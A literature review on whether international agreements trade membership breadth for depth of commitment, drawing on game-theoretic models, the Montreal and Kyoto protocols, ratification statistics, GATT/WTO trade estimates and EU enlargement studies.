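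In Stone and colleagues' own model, a leading state asks every contributor to make the same effort. Large states gain more from their own contributions than small ones, so the smallest members drop out first as the demand rises. Uniform demands therefore usually produce a tradeoff between breadth and depth, but not always. In one example with five potential members, the leading state's best demand falls by about 4 percent, from 14.47 to 13.89, when it extends the coalition from the two largest members to all five. In another, where members differ less in size, it rises from 10.45 to 14.88. Stone and colleagues also concede that the best agreement with country-specific quotas would include every state, though they consider such agreements unrealistic.

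One reason governments might prefer common rules even when they could tailor them is that a government that can negotiate its own target has an incentive to exaggerate how hard the target would be to meet. States can't exaggerate in this way in Gilligan's model, because every state knows what the others want, and they agree in the first round.

A laboratory experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels suggests that individual targets can also make the agreement shallower. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* compared bargaining over individual commitments, as in the Paris climate agreement, over a complex set of common commitments, as in Kyoto, and over one minimum contribution for everyone. In the set-up described in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, four people with unequal stakes negotiated a binding contract by computer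 for real money, with no mention of the climate. Negotiating a uniform minimum worked substantially better than either alternative.

One plausible explanation is that arguing for a lower common minimum also reduces what everyone else must give, while arguing for a lower individual target mostly helps the person making the argument. Bargaining among four people over a contract that nobody can break is very different from a world climate conference. Still, the result challenges Gilligan's model, in which uniformity creates the tradeoff, because uniformity may make bargaining more productive in practice.

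Agreements with individual targets also have terms that apply to every member. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) asserts that all multilateral agreements face a tradeoff between breadth and depth, which is too sweeping if Gilligan is right, but its example of the Paris Agreement shows how these shared terms can be weakened. Each government chooses its own target under the agreement, so by his argument, including the United States should not have weakened anyone else's commitment. However, because negotiators expected trouble in the US Senate, they settled on a structure with few legal obligations, which the president could accept without the Senate's approval. That structure applied to every member, so a reluctant state can dilute the legal force of a treaty, and perhaps its inspections or penalties, even when the targets are tailored.

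### Paying for tailored terms

Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* models a founding state that offers others a benefit in return for joining. A single multilateral treaty offers everyone the same benefit, which must be large enough to attract the most reluctant member. The others then get more than they needed, and Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate bilateral deals avoid the surplus by tailoring the benefit to each state, but the founder must negotiate and maintain each one.

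Suppose a founder could recruit five states. Four would join for benefits worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fifth would join only for 20, and each agreement costs the founder 4 to negotiate and run. One uniform treaty would cost 104, because every state would get 20. Five bilateral deals would cost 50. The cheapest way to include everyone costs 44 and combines a treaty that offers the first four states 4 each with a bilateral deal for the fifth. The fifth state accounts for 24 of that, so if its membership is worth less than 24 to the founder, the founder would do better to leave it out.

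This answer is more qualified than Gilligan's. Founders can avoid diluting the treaty by tailoring terms, but the most reluctant states are also the hardest to include. Thompson and Verdier expect the uniform part of such an arrangement to be shallow and most of the depth to come from the bilateral deals. They think an arrangement can be broad only if the burden of complying does not rise steeply from one state to the next.

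The calculation also depends on knowing what concessions each state would require to join. If the founder can't tell which states are really reluctant, all of them will claim to be. It would then have to give every state the concessions meant for the most reluctant, and conduct many separate negotiations as well, so it would do better to offer one set of terms for states to accept or reject. Thompson and Verdier point out that governments in climate and trade talks are often unsure of each other's domestic constraints, so this problem can arise in practice.

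Thompson and Verdier compare the model with four areas of international law, including foreign investment, human rights and trade. Foreign investment is governed mainly by more than 2,700 bilateral treaties, which follow a standard structure and are easy to negotiate. Human rights treaties are mostly multilateral, broad and shallow, which they attribute partly to founders' unwillingness to give up much to change how other governments treat their own citizens. Trade combines a multilateral core with separate deals, such as the one that gave Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru duty-free access to the United States for almost all their goods. These cases fit the model reasonably well, but they are not a strong test because Thompson and Verdier chose them as illustrations and made their own judgments about whether the costs in each were high or low.

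The Kyoto Protocol shows a risk of tailoring commitments to individual states. It exempted developing countries from binding targets and varied the targets for richer ones. The European Union then let Japan, Canada and Russia count more of the carbon that their land absorbs towards their targets, and all three ratified. This concession left other members' targets intact, as Gilligan would predict, but the protocol gained members partly by making their commitments easier to meet. Only 38 countries accepted binding targets, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

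Founders can instead keep the obligation the same and vary what states receive for accepting it. Thompson and Verdier mention that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons combines a multilateral treaty with bilateral security guarantees, mostly from the United States. Under the treaty, all members without nuclear weapons make the same promise not to acquire them, but only some have an American guarantee. Founders can bring a reluctant state into a total ban this way, without weakening the ban with an exception, if someone is willing to provide the extra benefit.

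## How does free riding limit membership and ambition?

Gilligan's heavy polluter had a reason to stay out of the treaty: it could benefit from the other states' cuts without making its own. When a treaty's benefits reach outsiders, every state faces this temptation, however much it cares about the treaty's goal. Free riding can therefore force a choice between breadth and depth even if all states are equally reluctant and members can adopt different policies.

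The economist Scott Barrett analysed free riding in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because nobody can force states to join or stay, a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

### Twenty identical states

The following example has 20 identical states and uses the same steps as a ten-country version of Barrett's model published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Each state gains 1 for every unit of pollution that anyone in the world abates (avoids emitting). It pays half the square of its own abatement. Its payoff is

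πᵢ = Q − qᵢ²/2

where Q is world abatement and qᵢ is the state's own. Without a treaty, each state abates 1 unit, because any more would cost it more than it gains. World abatement is 20 and each state's payoff is 19.5.

Suppose k states form a treaty and maximise their joint gain. Each unit of abatement is worth k to the group, so each member abates k units, while outsiders still abate 1 each. With three members and 17 outsiders, the world total is 3 × 3 + 17 = 26 units.

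Each of the three members gets 21.5. If one left, the other two would abate only 2 units each, and the leaver would also get 21.5. The FAO version assumes that an indifferent state joins, so all three stay. The treaty stops at three members because a fourth state gets 25.5 as an outsider and would get only 24 as a member.

If all 20 states cooperated fully, each would abate 20 units, for a world total of 400, and receive a payoff of 200. But a state that left would receive 361.5, because the other 19 would still abate 19 units each. It is credible that they would cut their abatement from 20 units to 19, since this would be in their own interest once a state left, but the cut is far too small to deter a state from leaving.

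The number three depends on the form of the payoffs. With other forms, the FAO paper reports stable treaties with anywhere from no members to every state. But when there are many states, large treaties form only where full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. The model also doesn't explain which three states would join, since each would rather stay out.

In the two-country tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the threat of a return to high tariffs could sustain substantial cuts. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, doubts that such threats work for a shared resource with many users. States that punish a free rider by polluting more also harm themselves, so they would be tempted to renegotiate instead. With three or more states, full cooperation may then be impossible to sustain. He adds that cooperation is often hardest where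 it would bring the largest gains, because those cases need the stiffest penalties.

### Asking for less

In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) examines agreements whose members aim below their joint optimum. If k members aim for a fraction a of that optimum, each abates ak units.

Consider a member that is thinking of leaving. If it does, the remaining members each reduce their abatement from ak to a(k − 1). Total abatement by members falls from ak² to a(k − 1)², which is a fall of a(2k − 1), and the leaver still abates 1 unit on its own. It therefore loses a(2k − 1) − 1 in benefits and saves a²k²/2 − 1/2 in costs. It stays if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

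a(2k − 1) − a²k²/2 − 1/2 ≥ 0

The stable treaty has the largest whole number of members that satisfies this condition. When a = 1, the condition simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which gives three members again. Lower values of a give larger treaties.

| Share of joint optimum | Stable members | Abatement per member | World total | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 26 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
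| 50% | 6 | 3 | 32 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| 25% | 14 | 3.5 | 55 | 48.9 | 54.5 |
| 18% | 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 65.5 | none left |

Fourteen members that aim for a quarter of their joint optimum each abate more than three members that aim for all of theirs, because the optimum grows with the number of members. Three members count only the benefits to three states, so their optimum is 3 units each. Fourteen members have an optimum of 14 units each, and a quarter of that is 3.5.

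The larger treaty is therefore much shallower than the treaty among three if depth means how close members come to what they could ideally achieve. But it is slightly deeper if depth means how much more they do than they would have done without a treaty, since each member abates 2.5 extra units instead of 2.

In this example, lowering a treaty's ambition can increase total abatement only until all 20 states have joined, after which it reduces abatement. Each member of a stable treaty abates at most about 3.7 units, whatever the treaty's size, so nearly all the improvement comes from recruiting more states. The best stable treaty achieves 72 units, less than a fifth of the 400 that full cooperation would achieve.

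Members of an existing treaty might agree to lower its ambition so that more countries join. If the three-member treaty became a six-member treaty at half ambition, payoffs would rise from 21.5 to 27.5 for the original members, from 25.5 to 27.5 for the three new members, and from 25.5 to 31.5 for the remaining outsiders. Finus shows more generally that outsiders will join an existing treaty on modest terms only if world emissions fall as a result.

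Barrett made a related case in *Consensus Treaties* (2002), finding that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one. He uses "consensus" to mean that every country concerned takes part, not that each can block the text. Spreading abatement across more countries is also cheaper when each further unit costs a country more than the one before. In the example, 14 members pay about 86 in total to abate 49 units, while three members would pay about 400 for the same amount.

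It is less clear why members would keep to a modest target. Once six states had joined at 3 units each, they could double their abatement and raise their payoffs from 27.5 to 32, but then some would leave. Each member would also gain by secretly abating less. Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, criticise earlier models for assuming that members comply with the treaty against their own interest. In their model, tradable emission permits and refunds make the modest target self-enforcing.

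They then assume that voters or governments appoint the officials who set emissions. If governments decide whether to join before appointing these officials, a modest target fails completely to widen membership. Members of a treaty at half ambition appoint officials who care twice as much about the damage, which restores the ambitious target, and the treaty shrinks again. But if the officials are already in place and also decide whether to join, a modest enough treaty attracts every country. The officials consider the treaty modest, but it achieves the ideal outcome for the governments that appointed them, which care less about the environment. This treaty would be both broad and deep, but it requires governments to let the officials decide whether to join, which parliaments that must ratify treaties rarely do.

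*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a public good that accumulates over many years, and finds that a small initial group can grow into a large one if its members cooperate only partially. These loose agreements are broader and shallower than tight ones, and they don't last as long. They still make every country better off in the model, so a treaty's early collapse does not prove that a stricter one would have been better.

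### Making outsiders pay

Every country benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it joins the Montreal Protocol, so the negotiators gave countries a further reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. Article 4 of the original protocol required members to ban imports of CFCs and other controlled substances from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. It also barred developing-country members from exporting these substances to non-members from 1993, and provided for a later ban on imports of products that contained them. The first members accounted for about 82 percent of CFC consumption, by Gilligan's figures, so a producer outside the treaty stood to lose most of its potential customers.

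The 20-state example shows how such a threat can help. Suppose that a treaty requires every member to abate 6 units. Joining raises a state's costs by 17.5, but its 5 extra units of abatement bring it a benefit of only 5, so it is 12.5 worse off. Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 1 for every member. A state will then join if it expects at least 13 others to be members. No state wants to join alone, but once all 20 have joined, none wants to leave. The world total is then 120, compared with the 72 that modest targets alone could achieve.

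Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them. If members also lost 1 for every outsider they stopped trading with, a state would join only if it expected at least 16 others to join. Negotiators can help states get past such a threshold by delaying a treaty's entry into force until enough of them have ratified it. Finus notes that almost all environmental agreements contain such a clause.

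The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because members had their own reason to do so. Without restrictions, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone some of the members' cuts. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members had never needed to carry out the threat. An implicit threat to restrict trade also helped persuade Russia to comply when it said it might not.

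The protocol rewarded membership too. Amendments agreed in 1990 created a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of compliance, and it had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries made up 29 percent of the states that ratified before the amendments and 88 percent of those that ratified afterwards, according to Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*. The fund probably explains part of this change, but most of the states that had not yet joined were developing countries anyway. Barrett points out that payments do not end free riding, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. In his view, the payments helped to make the trade threat fair to countries that could not afford to comply.

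The Kyoto Protocol had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limit for that period also required the country's consent, so the country could insist on a looser one to offset the penalty. It could also exceed the next limit.

Barrett doubts that climate negotiators could have copied the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Making almost any product emits greenhouse gases, and making two identical products can produce very different emissions, so a border tax based on each product's emissions would be hard to calculate. Broad sanctions would avoid this calculation, but countries might see them as illegitimate and retaliate. He recommends separate treaties for particular gases and industries, each with whatever enforcement suits it.

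In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of each product's emissions. In his model of the world economy, coalitions without a penalty were stable only if they did very little to cut emissions, whereas a small tariff could sustain a large coalition that made substantial cuts. Members would also have an incentive to impose the tariff, since a large trading bloc can gain from a modest tariff. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and a trade war could remove much of that gain.

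### Would CFC use have fallen anyway?

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade restrictions and payments work only if the treaty changed what countries did. In 1994 Barrett wrote that it might not have improved much on what countries would have done separately, but by 2008 he thought it had made "a huge difference".

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested the sceptical view that each country simply did what suited it. If that were true, richer countries should have cut CFCs more, because they could afford to spend more on protecting the ozone layer. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in cuts in the late 1980s, and suggested that the Montreal Protocol might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".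 Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, reached a similar conclusion and reported that countries that did not ratify between 1986 and 1989 still cut their emissions by an average of 41 percent.

Swanson and Mason reply that many of those countries were preparing to join. A developing country qualified for a ten-year delay, and later for access to the fund, only if it used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person. Developing countries therefore had a reason to cut their use early, but also to delay ratifying while talks about money were unfinished. If this is right, the treaty was already influencing countries that the sceptics counted as evidence against it.

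The data are also in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that Murdoch and Sandler had relied largely on estimated emissions, which overstated the cuts and appeared to create a false link between cuts and income. When he repeated the test with the figures countries reported to UNEP, the link did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had to act on the estimates, and that stockpiling may have distorted the UNEP figures. The estimates may have shaped what governments believed about one another, but that does not make them a better measure of what each government did.

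The 1986 baseline for the Montreal Protocol's cuts may be misleading too. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by 6.15 percent a year from 1983 to 1987. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence that producers raised output partly to improve their bargaining position. Higher output before the deal meant a looser limit after it, so some of the early cuts may only have reversed an increase that the negotiations had caused. The finding is tentative because, with the data they had, the researchers had to treat all producers outside the United States as a single player.

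Using data on 29 countries from 1976 to 1988, Swanson and Mason also estimated that CFC production rises with income until a country reaches about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, and then falls. Most countries were far below that level. They projected that world production would have tripled over the following fifty years without the protocol.

The tripling is a rough guess, because the turning point is close to the highest income in the sample and the researchers had to reconstruct national production from indirect evidence. The projection also assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they did before 1989. But stronger evidence that CFCs destroy ozone appeared shortly after the protocol was adopted, and cheaper substitutes might have spread without it. Still, the sceptics' evidence covers only the first cuts and does not explain why developing countries with growing demand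 for refrigerators would have given up CFCs without the fund or the trade restrictions.

### When the weakest participant decides the result

Countries are strongly tempted to free ride in Barrett's model because the benefit depends on total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever country emits it, so one country's cuts can make up for another's inaction. A treaty without some states can still achieve a lot if it covers a large share of emissions.

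Other goods depend on the participant that does least, which economists call the weakest link. Disease eradication is the standard example. Smallpox last spread naturally in Somalia in 1977, and until it was eliminated there, every other country had to keep guarding against its return. Extra vaccination in France could not make up for an outbreak in Somalia.

Suppose the benefit to each of the 20 states is four times the lowest effort that any of them makes, and costs are the same as before. If all make an effort of 4, each gets 8. A state that reduced its effort to 3 would get 7.5, because it would lower its own benefit as well as everyone else's. No state wants to free ride, so the best outcome for the group is self-enforcing. But if all make an effort of only 2, no state gains by doing more on its own. Each state needs assurance that the others will do more, and a treaty can provide it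 by setting a common standard and checking that everyone meets it.

An agreement on a weakest-link good therefore depends partly on breadth, and leaving out a state to get deeper commitments from the rest would be self-defeating. If the weakest state lacks money or expertise, the others have good reason to help it. If it cares less about the result, it can hold out for payment up to the value of the whole project to the others.

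## What do existing treaties show about membership and depth?

The free-riding models imply that a treaty loses potential members as its obligations become more demanding, unless joining brings some extra benefit. Researchers have tested this by counting how many governments ratify different environmental treaties. Others have asked whether, conversely, agreements with more members achieve less. The answers could differ, because a demanding treaty might deter states whose membership would not have weakened it.

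### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets or a dispute procedure, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. They then fitted a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary widely:

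expected ratifications = years open × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the score for one feature, and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. A feature therefore multiplies the expected total by a fixed factor. For numerical targets, b is −0.356 and exp(−0.356) is 0.70, so a treaty with targets gets 30 percent fewer ratifications than an otherwise similar treaty without them.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
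|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Protects a global public good | −45% | Yes |

The results for targets and global public goods fit the theory. States seem reluctant to make precise promises, and they are less likely to join a treaty when they would benefit without joining. The result for secretariats surprised Bernauer and colleagues, who had expected a secretariat to attract members. They suggest that treaties with a new secretariat may have more ambitious agendas, but the secretariat effect is no longer statistically significant when they leave out protocols.

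Dispute settlement attracts members mainly in its milder forms. Treaties that send disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, had significantly more ratifications, but treaties with their own elaborate procedures did not.

The estimated effect of assistance to developing countries is too large to take literally. The model predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol but only about nine without assistance, even though 37 industrialised countries and the European Community accepted binding targets under it. Negotiators probably offer assistance most often when they need many poor countries to join, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, so some of these treaties would have had many members without it. Assistance probably does attract some members, since the effect was stronger among the poorest countries.

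### What the ratification counts miss

Scoring each feature as present or absent hides large differences between treaties. Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol have identical scores on every feature, even though Montreal's threat of trade restrictions was much stronger than Kyoto's penalty for missing a target. The model therefore predicts about eight ratifications a year for both. Its predicted totals, 145 for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto, differ only because Montreal had been open for ten years longer. The actual totals were 164 and 109. Bernauer and colleagues tried finer scales but found that most treaties did not fit the categories and that the scores became much less reliable.

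This weakens the finding that enforcement does not deter members. If most enforcement clauses carry no serious penalty, governments have no reason to avoid them, and the study can't show how governments would react to one. The scores also describe each treaty as a whole, although obligations may differ between members. For example, most of Kyoto's 109 ratifications came from countries that had no target.

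Selection bias is a problem here too, because the data include only treaties that negotiators concluded. If governments dilute a demanding proposal until almost everyone can accept it, the result appears in the data as an undemanding treaty with many members. Bernauer and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter states, and they accept that a tradeoff may exist during bargaining.

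They doubt that this explains everything, because if negotiators could tailor every treaty to what states would accept, all treaties should have similar numbers of ratifications. That is a reasonable objection to the extreme version of the argument, but negotiators could have weakened many treaties substantially and still misjudged how many states would ratify them.

### A second look at the same treaties

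Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. Both had worked on the earlier study, and they used its scores for treaty features. But they examined whether each of 162 countries ratified each of 220 treaties in each year from 1950 to 2000, so they could account for a country's income, political system and neighbours. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement.

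In any given year, a country's odds of ratifying a hard treaty were almost 24 percent lower than for a soft one. The absolute difference was only about 0.1 percentage points, but a country ratified a given treaty in fewer than 1 percent of the yearly observations, so small annual differences can add up.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Bernauer and colleagues' model, adding targets, monitoring and enforcement to a treaty reduces its expected ratifications by about 21 percent, while adding targets and dispute settlement reduces them by about 10 percent. Either combination would make a treaty "hard" by Spilker and Koubi's definition. All five hard treaties in Spilker and Koubi's table of examples have numerical targets, so targets may account for much of the deterrent effect in both studies.

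Spilker and Koubi found the same pattern whether they counted a treaty as hard for having just one of the features or only if it had all three. Their conclusion that any one feature is enough to deter ratification goes too far, because grouping the features can't show what each does separately. Their result also held when they accounted for treaties that give some countries lighter obligations, which partly answers the concern about Kyoto's members without targets.

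Domestic rules also affected ratification. Countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority had about 32 percent lower odds of ratifying than those that need no legislative approval. A simple majority requirement made no significant difference. The supermajority effect was not only due to the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. A state can therefore support a demanding treaty during negotiations and still fail to join it.

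### Did world trade rules become less effective as membership grew?

Bearce and colleagues studied the reverse question using trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012. They measured de facto depth as how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the GATT or the WTO than a gravity model would predict from their other characteristics. They controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and for anything that changed a country's overall imports or exports in a particular year.

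They then let the effect of shared membership depend on the total number of members:

effect = a + b × ln(members)

If an institution starts out effective and weakens as it grows, a is positive and b is negative. The effect is on a logarithmic scale, so an effect of 0.19 means about 21 percent more trade.

In the published results, the GATT effect was 0.19 with ten members and became statistically insignificant at about 60 members, around 1964. The WTO effect was 0.40 with 98 members and became insignificant at about 148, around 2005. A 2021 working paper gives the starting values as 0.18 and 0.39. The WTO's starting value may be too low, since the coefficients in the working paper's main table imply about 0.65 for 98 members.

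The working paper also used two other methods. The first, a Poisson method, uses the actual value of trade instead of its logarithm and can include pairs that trade little or nothing. The second uses fewer controls and a dataset from *Institutions in International Relations* (Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz, 2007). That dataset also counts countries and territories that took part in the GATT without formally joining.

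| Method | GATT with about ten members | GATT as it grew | WTO with 98 members | WTO as it grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 21% more trade | Insignificant from about 60 members | 49% more trade | Insignificant from about 148 members |
| Poisson | No significant effect | No significant effect | More than double the trade | Insignificant from about 125 members |
| Fewer controls | More than double the trade | Weaker but still significant | About 15% more trade | Insignificant from about 134 members |

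The WTO's effect weakens under all three methods, although its initial size varies widely. The evidence that the GATT's effect weakened is much less secure. Under the Poisson method, the GATT had no effect that could weaken. Under the main method, its estimated b was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, so the data are compatible with no decline. When Bearce and colleagues analysed the GATT years separately, b was −0.10 with the same standard error, which is borderline. For the WTO, b was −1.49 with a standard error of 0.48, a much clearer decline.

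An effect can also lose statistical significance without shrinking, if the estimate becomes less precise. Goldstein and colleagues had pointed out that few countries remained outside the WTO, mostly Middle Eastern states, formerly communist countries and microstates. Bearce and colleagues control for how much each of these countries traded overall, but there are still few nonmembers left to compare with members.

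Bearce and colleagues also compared the GATT and WTO with preferential trade agreements, which usually have far fewer members. Under their main method, sharing a preferential agreement was associated with about 51 percent more trade, compared with averages of 7 percent for the GATT and 15 percent for the WTO. They take this as further evidence that narrower institutions are deeper. But countries often choose partners for these agreements because they already expect trade between them to grow. With fewer controls, the GATT and WTO together have a larger effect than preferential agreements.

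### Was it membership, or just time?

Other changes over the same decades could explain the declining effect of the GATT and WTO. Governments may have made the easiest tariff cuts first. Trade law also became more complex, and countries found other ways to restrict imports, such as product regulations. Wider membership could have caused some of these changes, if new members blocked rules that would have closed gaps in trade law.

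The working paper's controls remove a country's rising or falling trade with everybody, but they don't remove changes over time in the advantage the study measures, that of members over non-members. The paper's claim to have removed time trends from the data is therefore only partly correct. The data contain about 680,000 observations but only one membership total per year, or 47 for the GATT and 18 for the WTO.

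The published article adds a more direct test, which lets the effect of membership also vary with the institution's age. In that test, the GATT's decline with membership became steeper, while the WTO's became gentler but remained statistically significant. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that both institutions declined only because they aged.

The analysis does not rule out more complicated explanations. Age and membership rose together in most years, so separating their effects requires assuming that the effect of age follows a particular curve. If the real trend had a different shape, for instance because trade rules suddenly mattered less after some economic change, the estimated effect of membership could include part of that trend. Later members also differed from the founders and may have gained less from joining for reasons unrelated to the institution's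 size.

### Did enlargement slow the European Union?

European Union membership grew in larger jumps, so the effects of enlargement are somewhat easier to distinguish from a gradual trend. Twelve countries, most of them formerly communist, joined in 2004 and 2007, raising the total from 15 to 27. Many politicians feared that so many new members would paralyse decision-making.

They had theoretical grounds for this fear. *Gridlock after Enlargement?* (Hertz and Leuffen 2009) explains that most theories of collective choice predict that a larger group will decide less efficiently. If more governments can block a change, fewer changes should pass. But Hertz and Leuffen found no significant link between a larger group and fewer European laws.

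In *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity of the European Union*, Toshkov (2017) examined the laws adopted from 1994 to 2014 and how long proposals took to pass. He found that enlargement had only a limited effect on either, but warned that its effects are extremely hard to separate from those of other changes in the same period, which included a new treaty and a financial crisis. In a summary for a wider audience, Toshkov concluded that there was no systematic evidence that the new members had slowed decisions or damaged the Union's ability to adopt common policies, despite several well-publicised disputes.

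One explanation is that the Union changed its rules as it grew. Nugent (2015) argues in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making* that every enlargement except the first helped improve decision-making by prompting treaty changes and other reforms. He accepts that the Union has passed fewer laws in recent years but attributes this to other causes.

Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014), in *Wider and deeper?*, similarly explain how widening can lead to deepening. Admitting a state that wants less integration may cause gridlock at first, which gives the other members a reason to change how they make decisions. The new rules may then allow more integration than before. In their account, the effect also depends on the newcomer's preferences. A state that wants roughly what existing members want should add little difficulty, while one more reluctant than all of them can block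 proposals that would otherwise have passed.

Existing members can also become more reluctant to integrate further. Schneider (2014), in *Domestic Politics and the Widening-Deepening Trade-Off in the European Union*, points out that European governments change often and that these changes affect how much members disagree. An election in a large founding state could therefore obstruct integration more than the accession of a small country that shares the majority's aims.

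This evidence counts against the prediction of paralysis, but it is less informative about depth. A count of laws gives a minor technical rule the same weight as a major transfer of power, so the count could hold steady even if the Union avoided difficult subjects. Nobody can observe what the original 15 members would have agreed to without the newcomers. Bearce and colleagues also blame the decline of the GATT and WTO on consensus, which gives every new member a veto, whereas the Union adopts many laws by majority vote.

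### Regional organisations and trade agreements

Slapin and Gray (2014), in *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations*, compared many organisations instead of following one over time. They used an expert survey to judge how deeply members cooperated and found no relationship between depth and the number of members.

They did find that organisations with more members had more ambitious goals and covered more subjects. They suggest this may create the impression of a tradeoff. If a large organisation promises a common market and a small one promises a modest tariff cut, and both achieve only the tariff cut, the large one looks like a failure even though it has produced as much cooperation as the small one.

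A comparison of this kind can still hide a tradeoff if large and small organisations differ in other ways. Gray and Slapin (2013) argued that countries with fewer opportunities to trade outside their region build stronger regional institutions and use them more. If larger organisations happened to form among such countries, this could offset any harm done by their size.

In a dissertation on 22 regional arrangements in the developing world, Chacha (2011) argued that larger membership makes economic cooperation harder to deepen because it brings more disagreement, strengthens the temptation to free ride, and makes reluctant governments more expensive to buy off. Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, examined 234 trade agreements and found support for this tradeoff when a group of states made its first agreement together,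 but not when the same group made a later one.

They think governments learn from the first agreement, which makes deeper cooperation possible. That would support Chayes and Chayes's defence of starting with shallow agreements. But groups that negotiate a second agreement are probably the ones for which the first worked well. Members that disagreed too much may never have returned to negotiate, which would make follow-up agreements look less affected by size than they really are.

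Chacha and Nussipov also found no tradeoff when an existing regional bloc made an agreement with an outside country. The bloc has its own procedures for settling differences among its members, so the talks resemble a two-party negotiation. An agreement between the European Union and Chile, for example, applies to more than two dozen countries, but Chile negotiates with a single team. This supports distinguishing the number of states an agreement binds from the number that have to settle its terms with one another.

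### How much of the conflict comes from measuring depth differently?

Some of the disagreement clearly comes from the choice of measure. In Slapin and Gray's data, larger regional organisations are deeper when depth is measured by their stated goals, but size and depth are unrelated when depth is measured by the experts' judgements of actual cooperation. Larger organisations might well do worse if the measure were how far each one fell short of its goals.

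The world trade system shows a similar split between de jure and de facto depth. Successive negotiations added rules and subjects while membership grew, so the texts suggest that breadth and depth increased together. Bearce and colleagues' trade estimates suggest that the effect on members' behaviour weakened over much of the same period. Both can be true if governments replaced the tariffs they gave up with other barriers. A 2015 study by Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff even found that, in a sample of international agreements, those that started with more members demanded more on paper.

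Written provisions are also a weak guide to how well an organisation works. Gray and Slapin found that experts' ratings of regional organisations' effectiveness depended less on how legally developed the organisations were than on the trade opportunities members had at the founding. Studies that score treaty texts may therefore miss much of what determines whether members cooperate.

But different measures of depth can't explain all the conflicting results. Spilker and Koubi scored the same features of treaty texts as Bernauer and colleagues but combined them into one category, which partly explains why their conclusions differ. The three sets of GATT estimates all measure depth by the extra trade between members, yet they range from no effect of the early GATT to more than a doubling of trade. Chacha and Nussipov's results suggest that agreements really do differ, since size seems to matter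 more when states have not negotiated together before.

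## Do consensus rules lead to the weakest acceptable text?

Consensus tends to produce the weakest acceptable text when the most reluctant state loses nothing by objecting. Bearce and colleagues blamed consensus for the declining effect of the GATT and the WTO on trade. But governments have sometimes paid a reluctant state to stop objecting, threatened it with something worse than the treaty, or adopted the text in another forum.

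### Consensus, unanimity and votes

Unanimity requires every state to vote in favour, while consensus requires only that nobody objects. *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) notes that only WTO members who are present can object. A government that dislikes a text but does not want the blame for blocking it can therefore let it pass without endorsing it.

Under majority voting, a set share of the states can adopt a text over the others' objections. Governments that lose a vote on a European Union law must still obey it, but a state that loses a vote on the text of a treaty can refuse to ratify the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a two-thirds vote the default rule for adopting a text at an international conference, but governments can choose a different rule and often choose consensus.

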